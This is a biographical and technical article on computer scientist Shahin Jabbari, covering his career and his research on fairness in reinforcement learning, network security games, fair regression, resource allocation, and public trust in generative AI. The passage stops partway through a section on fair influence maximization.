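# Shahin Jabbari: career and research on fairness, explanation and recourse in algorithmic decisions

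## Career, collaborators and public statements

Shahin Jabbari is an assistant professor of computer science at Drexel University in Philadelphia. He works on machine learning and game theory, and many of his papers concern algorithms that make or guide decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or which defendants a court treats as high risk. Much of this work examines what happens when an algorithm's decisions change the people, data or options involved in its later decisions. Nearly all of his papers have several authors. Most of the theory papers list them alphabetically, so the order of names on those papers does not show who did what.

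### Fairness, utility and feedback

Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. Among the applicants are 200 who would repay, 100 from each of two neighborhoods. The algorithm approves 90 of the 100 from the first neighborhood but only 60 of the 100 from the second. *Utility* is the quantity a decision-maker wants to maximize, which for the bank is profit. A *fairness constraint* is a mathematical condition on how the algorithm may treat people or groups while pursuing that goal.

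*Group fairness* compares statistics across groups. A regulator might require equal approval rates among people who would repay, and the bank could comply by approving more applicants from the second neighborhood or fewer from the first. Either way, the bank gives up the lending rule it had chosen for profit. If that rule was the most profitable one available, the new one cannot earn more.

*Individual fairness* compares individual people. It might require that a safer applicant never have a lower chance of a loan than a riskier one. A bank can violate this requirement even when its approval rates are equal across groups. For example, it could equalize the rates by drawing lots among the people it had refused in the second neighborhood and approving those selected. A risky applicant in that draw would then have a better chance than a somewhat safer one refused in the first neighborhood.

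The bank finds out whether people repay only when it lends to them. The 40 good borrowers it refused in the second neighborhood leave no repayment record, so next year's model trains on data without them, and the bank may well repeat its mistake. This is a *feedback loop*, in which the algorithm's decisions change the conditions it later operates under.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Fairness And Feedback In Learning And Games* (2019), Jabbari named other sources of unfair results, including biased historical records and too little data on minority groups. He also noted that researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness, some of which cannot hold together except in trivial cases. Somebody therefore has to choose a definition, and it makes sense to ask how much each one reduces utility.

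### From Alberta to Pennsylvania

Jabbari earned a master's degree at the University of Alberta in 2011, under the longer surname Jabbari Arfaee. Robert Holte and Sandra Zilles supervised his thesis, *PAC-Learning with Label Noise*, which is about learning from mislabeled examples. The thesis gives the example of a tired expert sorting brain scans by whether they show a tumor. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard model of learning in which an algorithm must, with high probability, find a nearly correct rule from a reasonable number of examples.

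The three turned this work into *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models* (Jabbari, Holte and Zilles, 2012), which won a best paper award at a conference that year. They allowed the chance of a wrong label to vary from case to case, whereas the simplest earlier models fixed it. They proved that the usual method, picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, can then fail. Their counterexample is abstract, but its numbers can be applied to the brain scans. Suppose three quarters of the scans are of a common kind that always shows a tumor, and the rest are of a rare kind that never does. The expert mislabels the common kind one time in four and the rare kind three times in four. Both kinds are therefore labeled "tumor" 75% of the time. A rule that answers "tumor" for every scan disagrees with 25% of the labels, while the true rule disagrees with 37.5%, so the usual method picks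 the wrong rule.

Their remedy was to work out what labels each candidate rule would produce after the noise, then choose the rule whose noisy labels best fit the data. This recovers the correct rule in the example, but it needs a good description of the noise. They concluded that no realistic model of noise was likely to give a general solution for every possible distribution of cases.

By 2012 Jabbari gave the University of California, Los Angeles, as his affiliation, and he did so again in a 2013 paper on crowdsourcing, the practice of paying many online workers small sums for small tasks. In *Adaptive Task Assignment for Crowdsourced Classification*, Ho, Jabbari and Vaughan (2013) studied which tasks to give each worker when skills differ and answers are unreliable. They weighted each worker's vote by skill. A worker who is right with probability *p* contributes (2*p* − 1)² to their guarantee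 against error. This is 0.64 for a worker who is right 90% of the time and 0.04 for one who is right 60% of the time, so the first contributes as much as sixteen of the second. Their algorithm tests each arriving worker on questions with known answers and uses the results to assign tasks. In experiments on synthetic data, this helped when workers were diverse or tasks varied in kind.

Jabbari was a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania from 2013 to 2019. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist who works on learning theory and game theory, advised him. Aaron Roth sat on his dissertation committee with Sampath Kannan, Sanjeev Khanna and Jamie Morgenstern. Roth also co-wrote four papers on fairness with Jabbari and Kearns, including a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning.

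Kearns and Roth belonged to a wider University of Pennsylvania group on fairness that included the criminologist Richard Berk. The university's *Fairness in Machine Learning* page lists Jabbari as one of the group's four students. The group pointed to COMPAS, a commercial score used in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The score was well calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending among black and white defendants. But among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were much more likely to be labeled "high risk". The group wanted to know which definitions of fairness can be satisfied at the same time and how much each one reduces accuracy.

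### The dissertation and its network games

Feedback connects the two halves of Jabbari's dissertation. The first half is about networks that people build for their own benefit and that then expose them to harm, and it contains no fairness constraints. Jabbari did this work with Kearns, Khanna, Morgenstern and, on different chapters, Sanjeev Goyal and Yu Chen. The second half is about machine learning, with chapters on reinforcement learning, regression and the allocation of scarce resources.

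In the basic game there are *n* players. Each may buy links to others at a price *C*<sub>E</sub> per link, and each may buy immunization at a price *C*<sub>I</sub>. An adversary then inspects the finished network and attacks one vulnerable player. The attack kills that player and every other vulnerable player whom it can reach without passing through an immunized one. A player's payoff is:

expected number of players in her connected part of the network after the attack − *C*<sub>E</sub> × (links she bought) − *C*<sub>I</sub> (if she immunized)

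A player who dies counts as having a connected component of size zero. The model allows for several adversaries. One attacks the largest vulnerable cluster, another attacks a vulnerable player at random, and a third tries to minimize the survivors' total payoff.

Suppose a game has 100 players, links and immunization are each priced at 2, and the adversary attacks the largest vulnerable cluster. One player immunizes and becomes a hub, and the other 99 each buy a link to her and stay vulnerable. Every vulnerable cluster then has one member, so the attack kills one outer player. An outer player survives with probability 98/99 and is then in a connected group of 99, including herself. Her expected group size is therefore 98, and her payoff is 96 after subtracting the price of her link. The hub's payoff is 97. Immunization would bring an outer player one extra unit for a price of 2, and a link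 between two outer players would make them the largest vulnerable cluster and therefore the target. No player can do better by changing only her own choices, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

In the older game without attacks, every equilibrium is either an empty network or a tree, a network with no redundant links. An attack gives players a reason to build backup routes, but Jabbari and his co-authors proved that, with at least four players, an equilibrium network has at most 2*n* − 4 links, less than twice the *n* − 1 links of a tree. Some equilibria reach that limit. The proof translates the network into an abstract one in which no cycle has a shortcut across it, then uses known limits on how many links such a network can have.

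The second result concerns welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs. If *n* players could all reach one another at no cost, welfare would be *n*². In any equilibrium with at least one link and one immunized player, it is at least *n*² minus a term that grows no faster than *n*<sup>5/3</sup>. So even though the players are selfish, the loss as a share of *n*² shrinks toward zero as the network grows. In the hub example, welfare is 9,601, compared with an *n*² of 10,000.

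Without the condition about links and immunization, which excludes trivial equilibria, the gap between the best possible welfare and welfare in the worst equilibrium has no upper limit. Jabbari and his co-authors also warned that the model is too simple to apply directly to banks, computer networks or epidemics, the cases that had motivated it.

The model assumes for simplicity that the attack always spreads. A later chapter lets it pass along each link only with some probability, as a disease would. Computing even one player's payoff then becomes intractable in general. For a random attack and expensive immunization, the chapter still shows that the number of links grows no faster than *n* log *n*. Welfare remains on the order of *n*², provided the network is not too dense.

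### Public health and cyber deception at Harvard

After Penn, Jabbari spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society (CRCS). Milind Tambe, who applies AI to public health and security, hosted him. In his CRCS profile, *Shahin Jabbari*, he described his focus as the ethical problems of interventions that work through social networks, such as those against suicide and tuberculosis. During the pandemic, he also worked on agent-based models of COVID-19, which simulate individual people and their contacts, and used game theory and reinforcement learning to look for policies.

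Jabbari's homepage lists the publications from the Harvard period. A 2020 paper in *PNAS*, with Bryan Wilder as first author, modeled how the dynamics of COVID-19 differed between Hubei, Lombardy and New York City. A 2021 paper applied reinforcement learning to active screening for recurrent diseases and was a finalist for a best paper award at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. Work on cyber deception modeled the camouflage of computer systems as a game between a defender and an attacker of limited rationality. It won the best paper award at the 2020 GameSec conference and led to experiments with human subjects. Jabbari continued to study epidemics after Harvard, and a 2025 journal article uses game theory to study epidemic control by several levels of authority.

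While at Harvard, Jabbari also began working with Himabindu Lakkaraju on explaining what a model has done. In the same period, he and Aida Rahmattalabi contributed equally to a paper on fairness in spreading information through social networks.

### Drexel

Jabbari joined Drexel University in fall 2021. He has taught courses on privacy, on privacy and trust, and on the theory of computation, as well as Responsible Machine Learning in 2022, 2024 and 2025. Drexel's *Shahin Jabbari, PhD*, a profile for journalists looking for experts, credits him with leading efforts to teach future computer scientists about the ethics of decision-making algorithms. Since 2024 he has been an action editor of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, handling submissions and their reviews. He has also served as an area chair for NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. His research at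 Drexel includes work with Kshitij Kayastha and Vasilis Gkatzelis on advice for people whom an algorithm has rejected.

Jabbari has also studied public views of AI with colleagues in information science, business and communication. In *The Evolving Meaning of Trust and Risk in Reddit Discourse about ChatGPT*, Gefen, Jabbari and colleagues (2024) compared Reddit posts from December 2022, January 2023 and January 2024. They represented words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts, and measured which words were closest to "ChatGPT", "trust" and "risk". At first, the words closest to "trust" were familiar from research on any new information technology, such as privacy and security. A year later, they found more attention to vulnerability, justice, equity and fairness. The work was at an early stage, and they promised more complex analyses.

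Jabbari was one of six authors on the larger follow-up, led by Rezvaneh Rezapour. For the preprint, *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), the team filtered nearly two million posts down to 197,618 about generative AI. Paid annotators labeled a sample of 2,987 posts for trust and distrust, with five people labeling each post, and the researchers tested language models on the same task. The journal version (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) covers 230,576 posts from 39 forums between November 2022 and June 2025. According to Drexel University's news release on the study, *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, about 31% of the posts expressed trust, 26% distrust and 41% neither.

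The five-point lead of trust over distrust should be treated with some caution, because labeling errors could easily affect a gap of that size. In the preprint, the annotators agreed only moderately with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the best classifier scored 0.78 out of 1 for accuracy. The finding about reasons is less uncertain. People mostly wrote about whether the tools worked, and personal experience was the most common ground for both trust and distrust. Ethical concerns were much less prominent, which seems somewhat at odds with the 2024 result. However, the methods differ, and words can drift toward "justice" and "fairness" while most posts are still about performance. The researchers also suggested that people may express ethical worries less openly on social media.

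### Public statements

Jabbari's public remarks about his own views are few and general. The fullest are in an interview for Drexel University's *Faculty Spotlight* during his first year there. He said he was passionate about ways AI and machine learning could improve daily life, but now mainly thought about "negative impacts of technology" and how to design systems that avoid many of them. He was also looking forward to teaching his first class and learning to write grants. His homepage lists his current focus as the ethical side of algorithmic decisions and ways AI can do some social good.

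The 2026 news release on the Reddit study quotes Aria Pessianzadeh on how practical people's judgments of AI were, and Rezapour on what the results mean for governance. It does not quote Jabbari. His homepage, the Drexel interview and his Harvard profile contain no statement on AI alignment, catastrophic risk from AI or AI legislation.

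## Fairness in reinforcement learning: a lower bound and an algorithm

A bank that has been refusing good borrowers can find this out only by lending to some of them. In *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that deals with such situations, an algorithm learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time, when its actions also change the situation it faces next. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which appeared at ICML in 2017, Jabbari, Joseph, Kearns, Morgenstern and Roth studied the effect of requiring such an algorithm to be fair while it is still learning. They proved that a relatively weak fairness constraint can make learning exponentially slower.

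### Long-term value in a hiring example

The paper's main example is a firm that can hire from the part of the applicant pool it knows well, or from a broader pool of people whose backgrounds differ from those of its current staff. Hiring from the broader pool may lower productivity at first but lead to stronger applicants later.

The firm's workforce and the available applicants make up the *state*. Each recruiting choice is an *action*, which brings a short-term *reward* and affects the next state. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards, so a reward *t* years away is multiplied by γ<sup>*t*</sup>.

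As an example with invented numbers, suppose the familiar pool brings a reward of 0.6 a year and changes nothing. The broader pool brings 0.4 in the first year, after which the firm earns 0.8 every year. If γ is 0.9, choosing the broader pool now is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.8 + … = 7.6. Choosing the familiar pool this year and the broader one next year is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 7.6 = 7.44. These totals are the *Q\** values of the two actions, where *Q\**(*s*, *a*) is the discounted reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on.

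The fairness constraint compares every pair of actions *a* and *a′* in every state *s*:

if *Q\**(*s*, *a*) ≥ *Q\**(*s*, *a′*), then the probability of choosing *a* must be at least the probability of choosing *a′*

The firm may therefore favor the broader pool but not the familiar one. If the two pools had equal *Q\** values, the rule would apply in both directions and the firm would have to choose each with the same probability. The algorithm must satisfy the rule at every step, with high probability, in any environment.

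Joseph, Kearns, Morgenstern and Roth had earlier used a similar definition, which compared immediate rewards, for bandit problems, where actions do not change the situation. Here that definition would forbid the firm from ever favoring the broader pool, because its immediate reward is 0.4 rather than 0.6. Jabbari and colleagues rejected the definition because it rules out any short-term sacrifice for a long-term gain. They also argued that a decision's long-term effects matter to whether it is fair.

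Fairness therefore depends on how patient the firm is. In this example, the familiar pool has the higher *Q\** value when the discount factor is below 0.5, so the firm is no longer allowed to favor the broader pool.

### Why fair learning can take exponentially long

The proof uses a chain of *n* states. In every state the learner can go "right", which moves it one state forward, or "left", which returns it to the start. Going right in the last state keeps the learner there. The reward is 0.5 in every state except the last, where it is either 0.5 or 1.

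If the last state gives a reward of 1, right is the better action in every state. If it gives 0.5, the two actions are equally good in every state, and a fair learner must choose them with equal probability. The learner cannot tell which case it is in until it reaches the last state. Because it has to be fair in both cases, it must in effect choose between the actions with equal probability at every step until then.

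With 20 states, the learner must move right 19 times in a row. A run of one move right takes two steps on average. If a run of some length takes *E* steps on average, a run one move longer takes 2(*E* + 1), because the extra move succeeds only half the time and a failure sends the learner back to the start. The averages are 2, 6, 14 and so on, reaching 2<sup>20</sup> − 2, or 1,048,574 steps, for a run of 19. A learner that always goes right arrives in 19 steps. With a third action that also leads back to the start, the fair learner's average rises to about 1.7 billion steps.

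Jabbari and colleagues proved that, with *k* actions, a fair algorithm needs on the order of *k*<sup>*n*</sup> steps before its performance is close to optimal. Without the fairness constraint, standard algorithms need a number of steps that is only polynomial in *n*.

Nevertheless, an optimal policy can be perfectly fair, for example by choosing at random among the best actions in each state. On the chain, this means always going right if the last state's reward is 1. If it is 0.5, the policy flips a coin in each state, which loses nothing because every state then has the same reward. A decision-maker who already knows the *Q\** values can therefore be fair without losing reward, and fairness reduces reward only when those values must be learned. Many fast learning algorithms treat untested actions as promising and try them first. The fairness constraint often forbids this, since it generally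 requires the learner to treat actions equally until it has evidence that one is better.

The chain is a worst case in which a single left move erases all progress. Few hiring processes resemble this, and the theorem gives no estimate of the delay in a typical environment.

### Two weaker rules

The authors then tried relaxing the constraint in two ways, each with a tolerance α.

*Approximate-choice fairness* applies the tolerance to probabilities, so the probability of choosing a worse action may exceed that of a better one by at most α. If α is 0.1, the learner on the 20-state chain can go right 55% of the time and left 45%. It then needs about 190,000 steps on average instead of a million. The time still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 with each additional state.

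*Approximate-action fairness* applies the tolerance to *Q\** values. The learner must not favor one action over another whose value is more than α higher, but it may favor either action when the gap is smaller. In the hiring example the values differ by 0.16, so with α at 0.2 the firm could favor either pool.

| Rule | Requirement | Lower bound on learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fairness | If *Q\**(*s*, *a*) ≥ *Q\**(*s*, *a′*), then P(*a*) ≥ P(*a′*) | *k*<sup>*n*</sup> |
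| Approximate-choice | If *Q\**(*s*, *a*) ≥ *Q\**(*s*, *a′*), then P(*a*) ≥ P(*a′*) − α | (*k* / (1 + *k*α))<sup>*n*</sup> |
| Approximate-action | If *Q\**(*s*, *a*) > *Q\**(*s*, *a′*) + α, then P(*a*) ≥ P(*a′*) | *k*<sup>*c*/(1 − γ)</sup>, with *c* between ½ and 1 |

The bound for approximate-action fairness does not grow with the number of states. Discounting makes distant rewards too small to create a difference of α, so the learner only has to look a limited number of steps ahead. The number of steps depends on 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

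The argument for this last bound reuses the chain, with a length that depends on γ and α, but it looks incomplete. Always going right is optimal whether the last state gives a reward of 0.5 or 1, and the paper shows elsewhere that every optimal policy satisfies approximate-action fairness, so this weaker rule does not force a learner to choose actions at random on these two chains. The argument would need another environment in which going left is better.

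### The Fair-E<sup>3</sup> algorithm

For approximate-action fairness, the authors designed an algorithm called Fair-E<sup>3</sup>. It adapts E<sup>3</sup>, an algorithm by Kearns and Satinder Singh that was the first to learn near-optimal behavior in polynomial time. Fair-E<sup>3</sup> works as follows:

1. **Random trajectories.** In a state it does not yet know, the algorithm takes a run of uniformly random actions, long enough that any later rewards would hardly count. Choosing uniformly at random is always fair.
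2. **The test for a known state.** A state becomes known after enough of these runs have started there. The algorithm can then estimate the state's reward, where each action leads and the *Q\** value of each action. E<sup>3</sup> has an easier test, but Fair-E<sup>3</sup> needs accurate *Q\** values before it can favor any action.
3. **Restricted action sets.** In known states, the algorithm discards actions whose estimated value is too far below the best. Any choice among the remaining actions is approximate-action fair. The best action always remains, so the restriction does not lower the reward that the algorithm can eventually earn.
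4. **Exploring or exploiting.** Using only the remaining actions, the algorithm plans one policy for earning reward within the known states and another for reaching an unknown state quickly. It simulates the exploration policy several times. If enough of the simulations reach an unknown state, it follows that policy, and otherwise it follows the policy for earning reward. Whenever it arrives in an unknown state, it goes back to random trajectories.

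At least one of the two policies always works. If the best overall policy stays within known states, the algorithm can nearly match it there. If the best policy soon leaves them, it provides a fair route to an unknown state. The quickest route might be unfair because it could rely on actions of much lower value, which the restricted action sets exclude.

With high probability, Fair-E<sup>3</sup> comes within a chosen error ε of optimal performance after a number of steps that, apart from logarithmic factors, is at most on the order of

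*n*<sup>5</sup> × *T* × *k*<sup>1/(1 − γ) + 5</sup> / (min(α<sup>4</sup>, ε<sup>4</sup>) × ε<sup>2</sup> × (1 − γ)<sup>12</sup>)

*T* measures how long the optimal policy takes to settle into its long-run pattern. Doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 32, but it roughly squares the time that exact fairness requires on the chain.

The guarantee is much weaker for decision-makers that give more weight to future rewards. With two actions, the factor *k*<sup>1/(1 − γ)</sup> is 1,024 when γ is 0.9 and more than 10<sup>30</sup> when γ is 0.99. The authors concluded from their lower bound that this exponential dependence is unavoidable under approximate-action fairness. They did not try to optimize the running time, and the paper contains no experiments. They left open whether another meaningful definition of fairness would allow learning in time polynomial in every quantity.

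### What the definition permits

The constraint forbids favoring a worse option but does not require favoring a better one. A firm could hire from group A whenever A is better and choose at random between A and B whenever B is better. If each group is better half the time, A gets 75% of the hires. Jabbari and colleagues called this "conditional discrimination" and acknowledged that their rule allows it. They intended the rule as a minimum that any fair algorithm should meet. The weakness of the rule makes the lower bound more striking, because even this much fairness greatly slows learning, but it also means Fair-E<sup>3</sup> guarantees less fairness.

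The rule applies at every step, including during learning, which is why it slows learning down. Jabbari and his coauthors defended it as a protection for the people an algorithm learns from. A job applicant turned away during training has still lost a job, and some systems never stop training. The authors also saw no way to exempt even a small share of decisions without allowing discrimination against an equally small group of people. However, the rule offers rather little protection while the learner knows little, because at that stage it only requires choosing at random between better and worse options.

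In the hiring example, the actions are policies, such as which population to recruit from, so the rule compares groups of applicants rather than individuals. The same model can therefore cover lending and college admissions, but it also measures a group's merit by its value to the firm. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, object that this measure can be unsuitable in other settings. Their example is fraud detection, where a higher fraud rate on one continent may not justify flagging more transactions by customers there. The 2017 rule would allow the extra flags if they led to higher long-term reward.

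Despite these limits, the authors saw some practical value in approximate-action fairness, because a firm that follows it has to gather solid evidence about every population before favoring one. They thought companies often knew much less about applicants from underrepresented groups.

### The turn to group outcomes

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) pointed out in *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* that the 2017 constraint becomes trivial once the environment is known, because the optimal policy always satisfies it. They separated the bank's profit from the benefit to borrowers and required the average benefit to be similar across groups. This requirement can reduce profit even for a bank that knows the environment perfectly. Much recent work follows this approach, though researchers disagree about which group outcome to use.

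In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) compared two fairness rules in a lending simulator where people who keep being refused gradually stop applying. When the lender had to approve creditworthy men and women at equal rates, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the lender had to reduce the gap in average wealth, nearly everyone received a loan, and the lender earned about two thirds of the maximum profit. The simulator probably overstates the benefits of the wealth-based rule, because borrowers who default lose no wealth. More selective lending might do better in a model where bad loans hurt borrowers.

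Equalizing outcomes can also leave everyone worse off. In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, Eaton, Hussing, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2025) maximize the reward of the group that gets the least. Every group then does at least as well as it would under any policy that gives all groups the same reward. Their method can also protect intersections of groups, such as women with low incomes, even though 20 yes-or-no attributes create about a million intersections. In small environments, it can use ordinary learning algorithms, including the original E<sup>3</sup>. The method avoids the exponential learning time of the 2017 rule, but its constraint applies to the policies that training produces and does not protect people during training.

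Group constraints do not remove the need to explore. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) showed that a lender's own repayment records can be misleading. If a lender compares approval rates for creditworthy people in two groups but looks only at those it approved, both rates will be 100%, however many creditworthy applicants it refused. The paper's algorithm predicts the missing outcomes, limits the error this can introduce and encourages exploration that improves the predictions. In partly synthetic tests, it was about as fair as an algorithm that had access to every outcome.

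Exploration alone may do little for fairness. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (2026) reports a simulation in which a standard exploration method, sometimes choosing a random action, raised the protected group's final ability only from 0.884 to 0.888.

Other researchers have changed what the constraint measures or where it applies:

- La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, penalize gaps in both past and expected rewards. In a simulated harvesting game this reduced total reward, but disadvantaged and other agents gave up similar shares.
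- *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) defines fairness as equal long-term gains in qualification across groups.
- *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) bears on a problem that the 2017 authors left open, how to make fairness hold across time and not just among the actions available at one moment. Keeping a full record of what each person has received becomes unmanageable over long periods, and gradually discounting the past keeps the record bounded.
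- *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) applies group constraints to reward models, which predict which of a language model's answers people prefer. The reward model should be equally accurate for different demographic groups.

Later researchers mostly cite the 2017 paper as a starting point and for its limits on exact fairness. In their survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Reuel and Ma (2024) credit it with beginning the field, and Cimpean and colleagues give those limits as a reason to use approximate measures. Palit and colleagues wrongly present its definition as a ban on making any group worse off than a baseline. Jabbari has since turned to group averages. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) cite the earlier result as showing that merit-based fairness is incompatible with maximizing utility, though more exactly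 the conflict arises during learning, since the optimal policy can be fair.

Merit-based rules are still used in bandit problems. *Meritocratic Fairness via $K$-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) requires each option's chance of selection to be proportional to its contribution. This is stricter than the 2017 rule and would forbid conditional discrimination, because a better option must always have a higher chance of selection.

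## What fairness costs in prediction, allocation and lending

The *price of fairness* measures how much utility a decision-maker loses by meeting a fairness constraint. For example, a lender might earn $100,000 a year with its most profitable rule and $80,000 with the most profitable rule that meets the constraint. The price can be expressed as the share lost, 1 − 80/100 = 0.2, or as a ratio, 100/80 = 1.25. Jabbari and his co-authors have used both forms, and for regression they compared prediction errors instead of profits.

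| Setting | Price of fairness | Value if fairness is free |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (2017) | error of the best fair model ÷ error of the best model | 1 |
| Allocating a scarce resource (2018) | people reached by the best allocation ÷ people reached by the best fair allocation | 1 |
| Spreading information (2020) | 1 − (reach with fairness ÷ reach without it) | 0 |
| Repeated lending (2026) | the highest value, over all cases the model allows, of 1 − (utility with fairness ÷ utility without it) | 0 |

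The 2026 formula describes the worst case, so it can give a high value even if most lenders would lose little by being fair. The loss also always depends on the chosen definition of fairness.

### Why definitions of fairness conflict

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, a review that Jabbari co-wrote, compared six definitions. They apply to tools that predict, for example, whether someone on parole will "fail" by committing a new offense. Each definition requires something to be equal across groups:

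- **Overall accuracy equality:** the share of all predictions that are correct.
- **Statistical parity:** the share of people predicted to fail.
- **Conditional procedure accuracy equality:** the false negative rate (the share of those who fail whom the tool misses) and the false positive rate (the share of those who succeed whom it wrongly flags).
- **Conditional use accuracy equality:** how often a prediction of failure is correct, and how often a prediction of success is.
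- **Treatment equality:** the ratio of false negatives to false positives.
- **Total fairness:** all of the above.

The review illustrates the conflict with invented counts for 1,000 women and 1,500 men:

| | Women | Men | Men, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, predicted to fail | 300 | 600 | 800 |
| Failed, predicted to succeed | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Succeeded, predicted to fail | 200 | 200 | 200 |
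| Succeeded, predicted to succeed | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Predictions of failure that are wrong | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Predictions of success that are wrong | 40% | 57% | 40% |

The *base rate*, here the share who fail, is 50% for women and 67% for men. Before the adjustment, men and women have the same false negative and false positive rates, but predictions of success are wrong more often for men. The adjustment removes this difference but makes the false negative rates unequal. Moving a cutoff to catch 200 more men who fail would normally also flag more men who succeed, so the results in the last column require a better predictor.

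The reason for the conflict is arithmetic. If the base rate is *b*, and the tool flags a share *t* of those who fail and a share *f* of those who succeed, then the share of failure predictions that are correct is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With *t* at 0.6 and *f* at 0.4, this is 60% for the women and 75% for the men. The review cites proofs by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and by Alexandra Chouldechova that the two kinds of conditional accuracy equality cannot both hold when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, which was the conflict in the dispute over COMPAS.

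Berk and colleagues also pointed out that groups can be made equal at different levels. A court could give black and white offenders equal prison terms by lengthening one group's sentences or shortening the other's. Recorded base rates may not be neutral either, since a criminal record can reflect earlier unjust treatment.

### Fair regression

Much the same team, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, measured the price of fairness on real data. Ordinary regression chooses the model with the smallest prediction error. They added a penalty for unfairness, so that the model minimizes

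prediction error + λ × unfairness

along with a standard penalty against overfitting. A larger λ gives fairness more weight. To measure unfairness, they formed pairs with one person from each group and compared the two predictions, giving more weight to pairs whose actual outcomes were similar.

The *individual* penalty squares each difference and then averages. The *group* penalty averages the differences before squaring, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. For example, two pairs might each consist of a man and a woman with identical outcomes. If the model scores the man 2 points higher in one pair and the woman 2 points higher in the other, the individual penalty is (4 + 4)/2 = 4 and the group penalty is 0. A hybrid version for yes-or-no outcomes allows cancellation only among pairs with the same outcome. All three penalties are convex, so standard methods can find the best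 model efficiently.

The six datasets covered income, crime rates in communities, reoffending (COMPAS), credit card default, bar exam results and prison sentences. On the COMPAS and default data, the model could reduce individual unfairness up to a point with almost no increase in error, but beyond that point error rose sharply. On the other four, accuracy fell at a fairly steady rate as fairness increased. Individual fairness usually reduced accuracy more than group fairness did. Building a separate model for each group made surprisingly little difference, although it reduced the loss of accuracy from group fairness on the bar exam data.

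A low price of fairness may mean only that the original model was not much better than predicting the same value for everyone. A constant prediction like that has no unfairness under any of the penalties, so the price cannot exceed the error of the best constant prediction divided by the error of the original model. If those errors are 0.25 and 0.20, the price is at most 1.25.

### Fair allocation and the Philadelphia data

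In regression, the data already exist. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) studies a decision-maker who has to collect them while distributing a limited resource, such as loans or police officers, among groups. The resource is meant to reach the *candidates* in each group, who are creditworthy applicants in lending and people who commit crimes in policing. An allocation is α-fair if a candidate's chance of being reached differs by at most α between any two groups. The definition does not protect anyone else, such as innocent people whom the police stop.

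What this requires depends on how well the decision-maker can find candidates. In the *random* model, officers stop people at random, so exact fairness means dividing officers in proportion to population. The most productive allocation sends them all to the group with the highest share of offenders. With ten groups of equal size, it can catch up to ten times as many offenders as the fair allocation. In the *precision* model, every officer catches a different offender as long as any remain, so *v* officers assigned to a group with *c* offenders catch the smaller of *v* and *c*.

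Under the precision model, if 20 officers make 20 arrests, the police learn only that there were at least 20 crimes. Elzayn and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about how crime varies from day to day, any algorithm that guarantees a nearly exact fair allocation must at some point send each group enough resources to cover half its population. Smaller allocations would leave open the possibility of rare days with far more crime than the police have observed.

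They avoided this by assuming that daily crime follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts whose only parameter is the average. Their algorithm estimates each district's average from the incomplete arrest counts, deploys the best fair allocation for those estimates, and updates them the next day. If the calculation would leave a district without officers, the algorithm repeats the previous day's allocation, because a district with no officers provides no data. The allocation converges to the best fair one.

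The experiment used crimes reported in 21 Philadelphia police districts from 2006 to 2016, an average of 563.88 a day. District 15 averaged 43.5 a day and District 1 averaged 11.35. It tested forces of 50 to 500 officers. With 400 officers, requiring fairness did not reduce the number of crimes caught once the share caught could differ by 4 percentage points between districts. With 50 officers, the same was true at 10 points. The result for 50 officers means little, because they can catch only about 9% of the crimes, so a tolerance of 10 points would allow a district to receive almost no officers.

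In a 2,000-round simulation with 500 officers, the algorithm settled on a nearly optimal fair allocation well before the end. It underestimated crime in every district, but the underestimates were consistent enough that the allocation was still right.

Fairness reduced arrests only slightly, in large part because of the precision model. Every test had more crimes than officers, so an officer moved to another district would usually still find a crime there. The simulation also treated reported crimes as all crimes and assumed that policing does not change how much crime occurs.

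### Reaching communities through a social network

A public health campaign has only a small number of people who can pass on information. In *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020, published at the AAAI conference in 2021), Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues studied whom to choose when some communities have fewer connections than others. Choosing people to maximize total reach can leave those communities out.

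Their method maximizes a *welfare function*. If community *c* has *N*<sub>c</sub> members and the campaign is expected to reach a share *u*<sub>c</sub> of them, welfare is

the sum over communities of *N*<sub>c</sub> × *u*<sub>c</sub><sup>*a*</sup> / *a*, with *a* below 1

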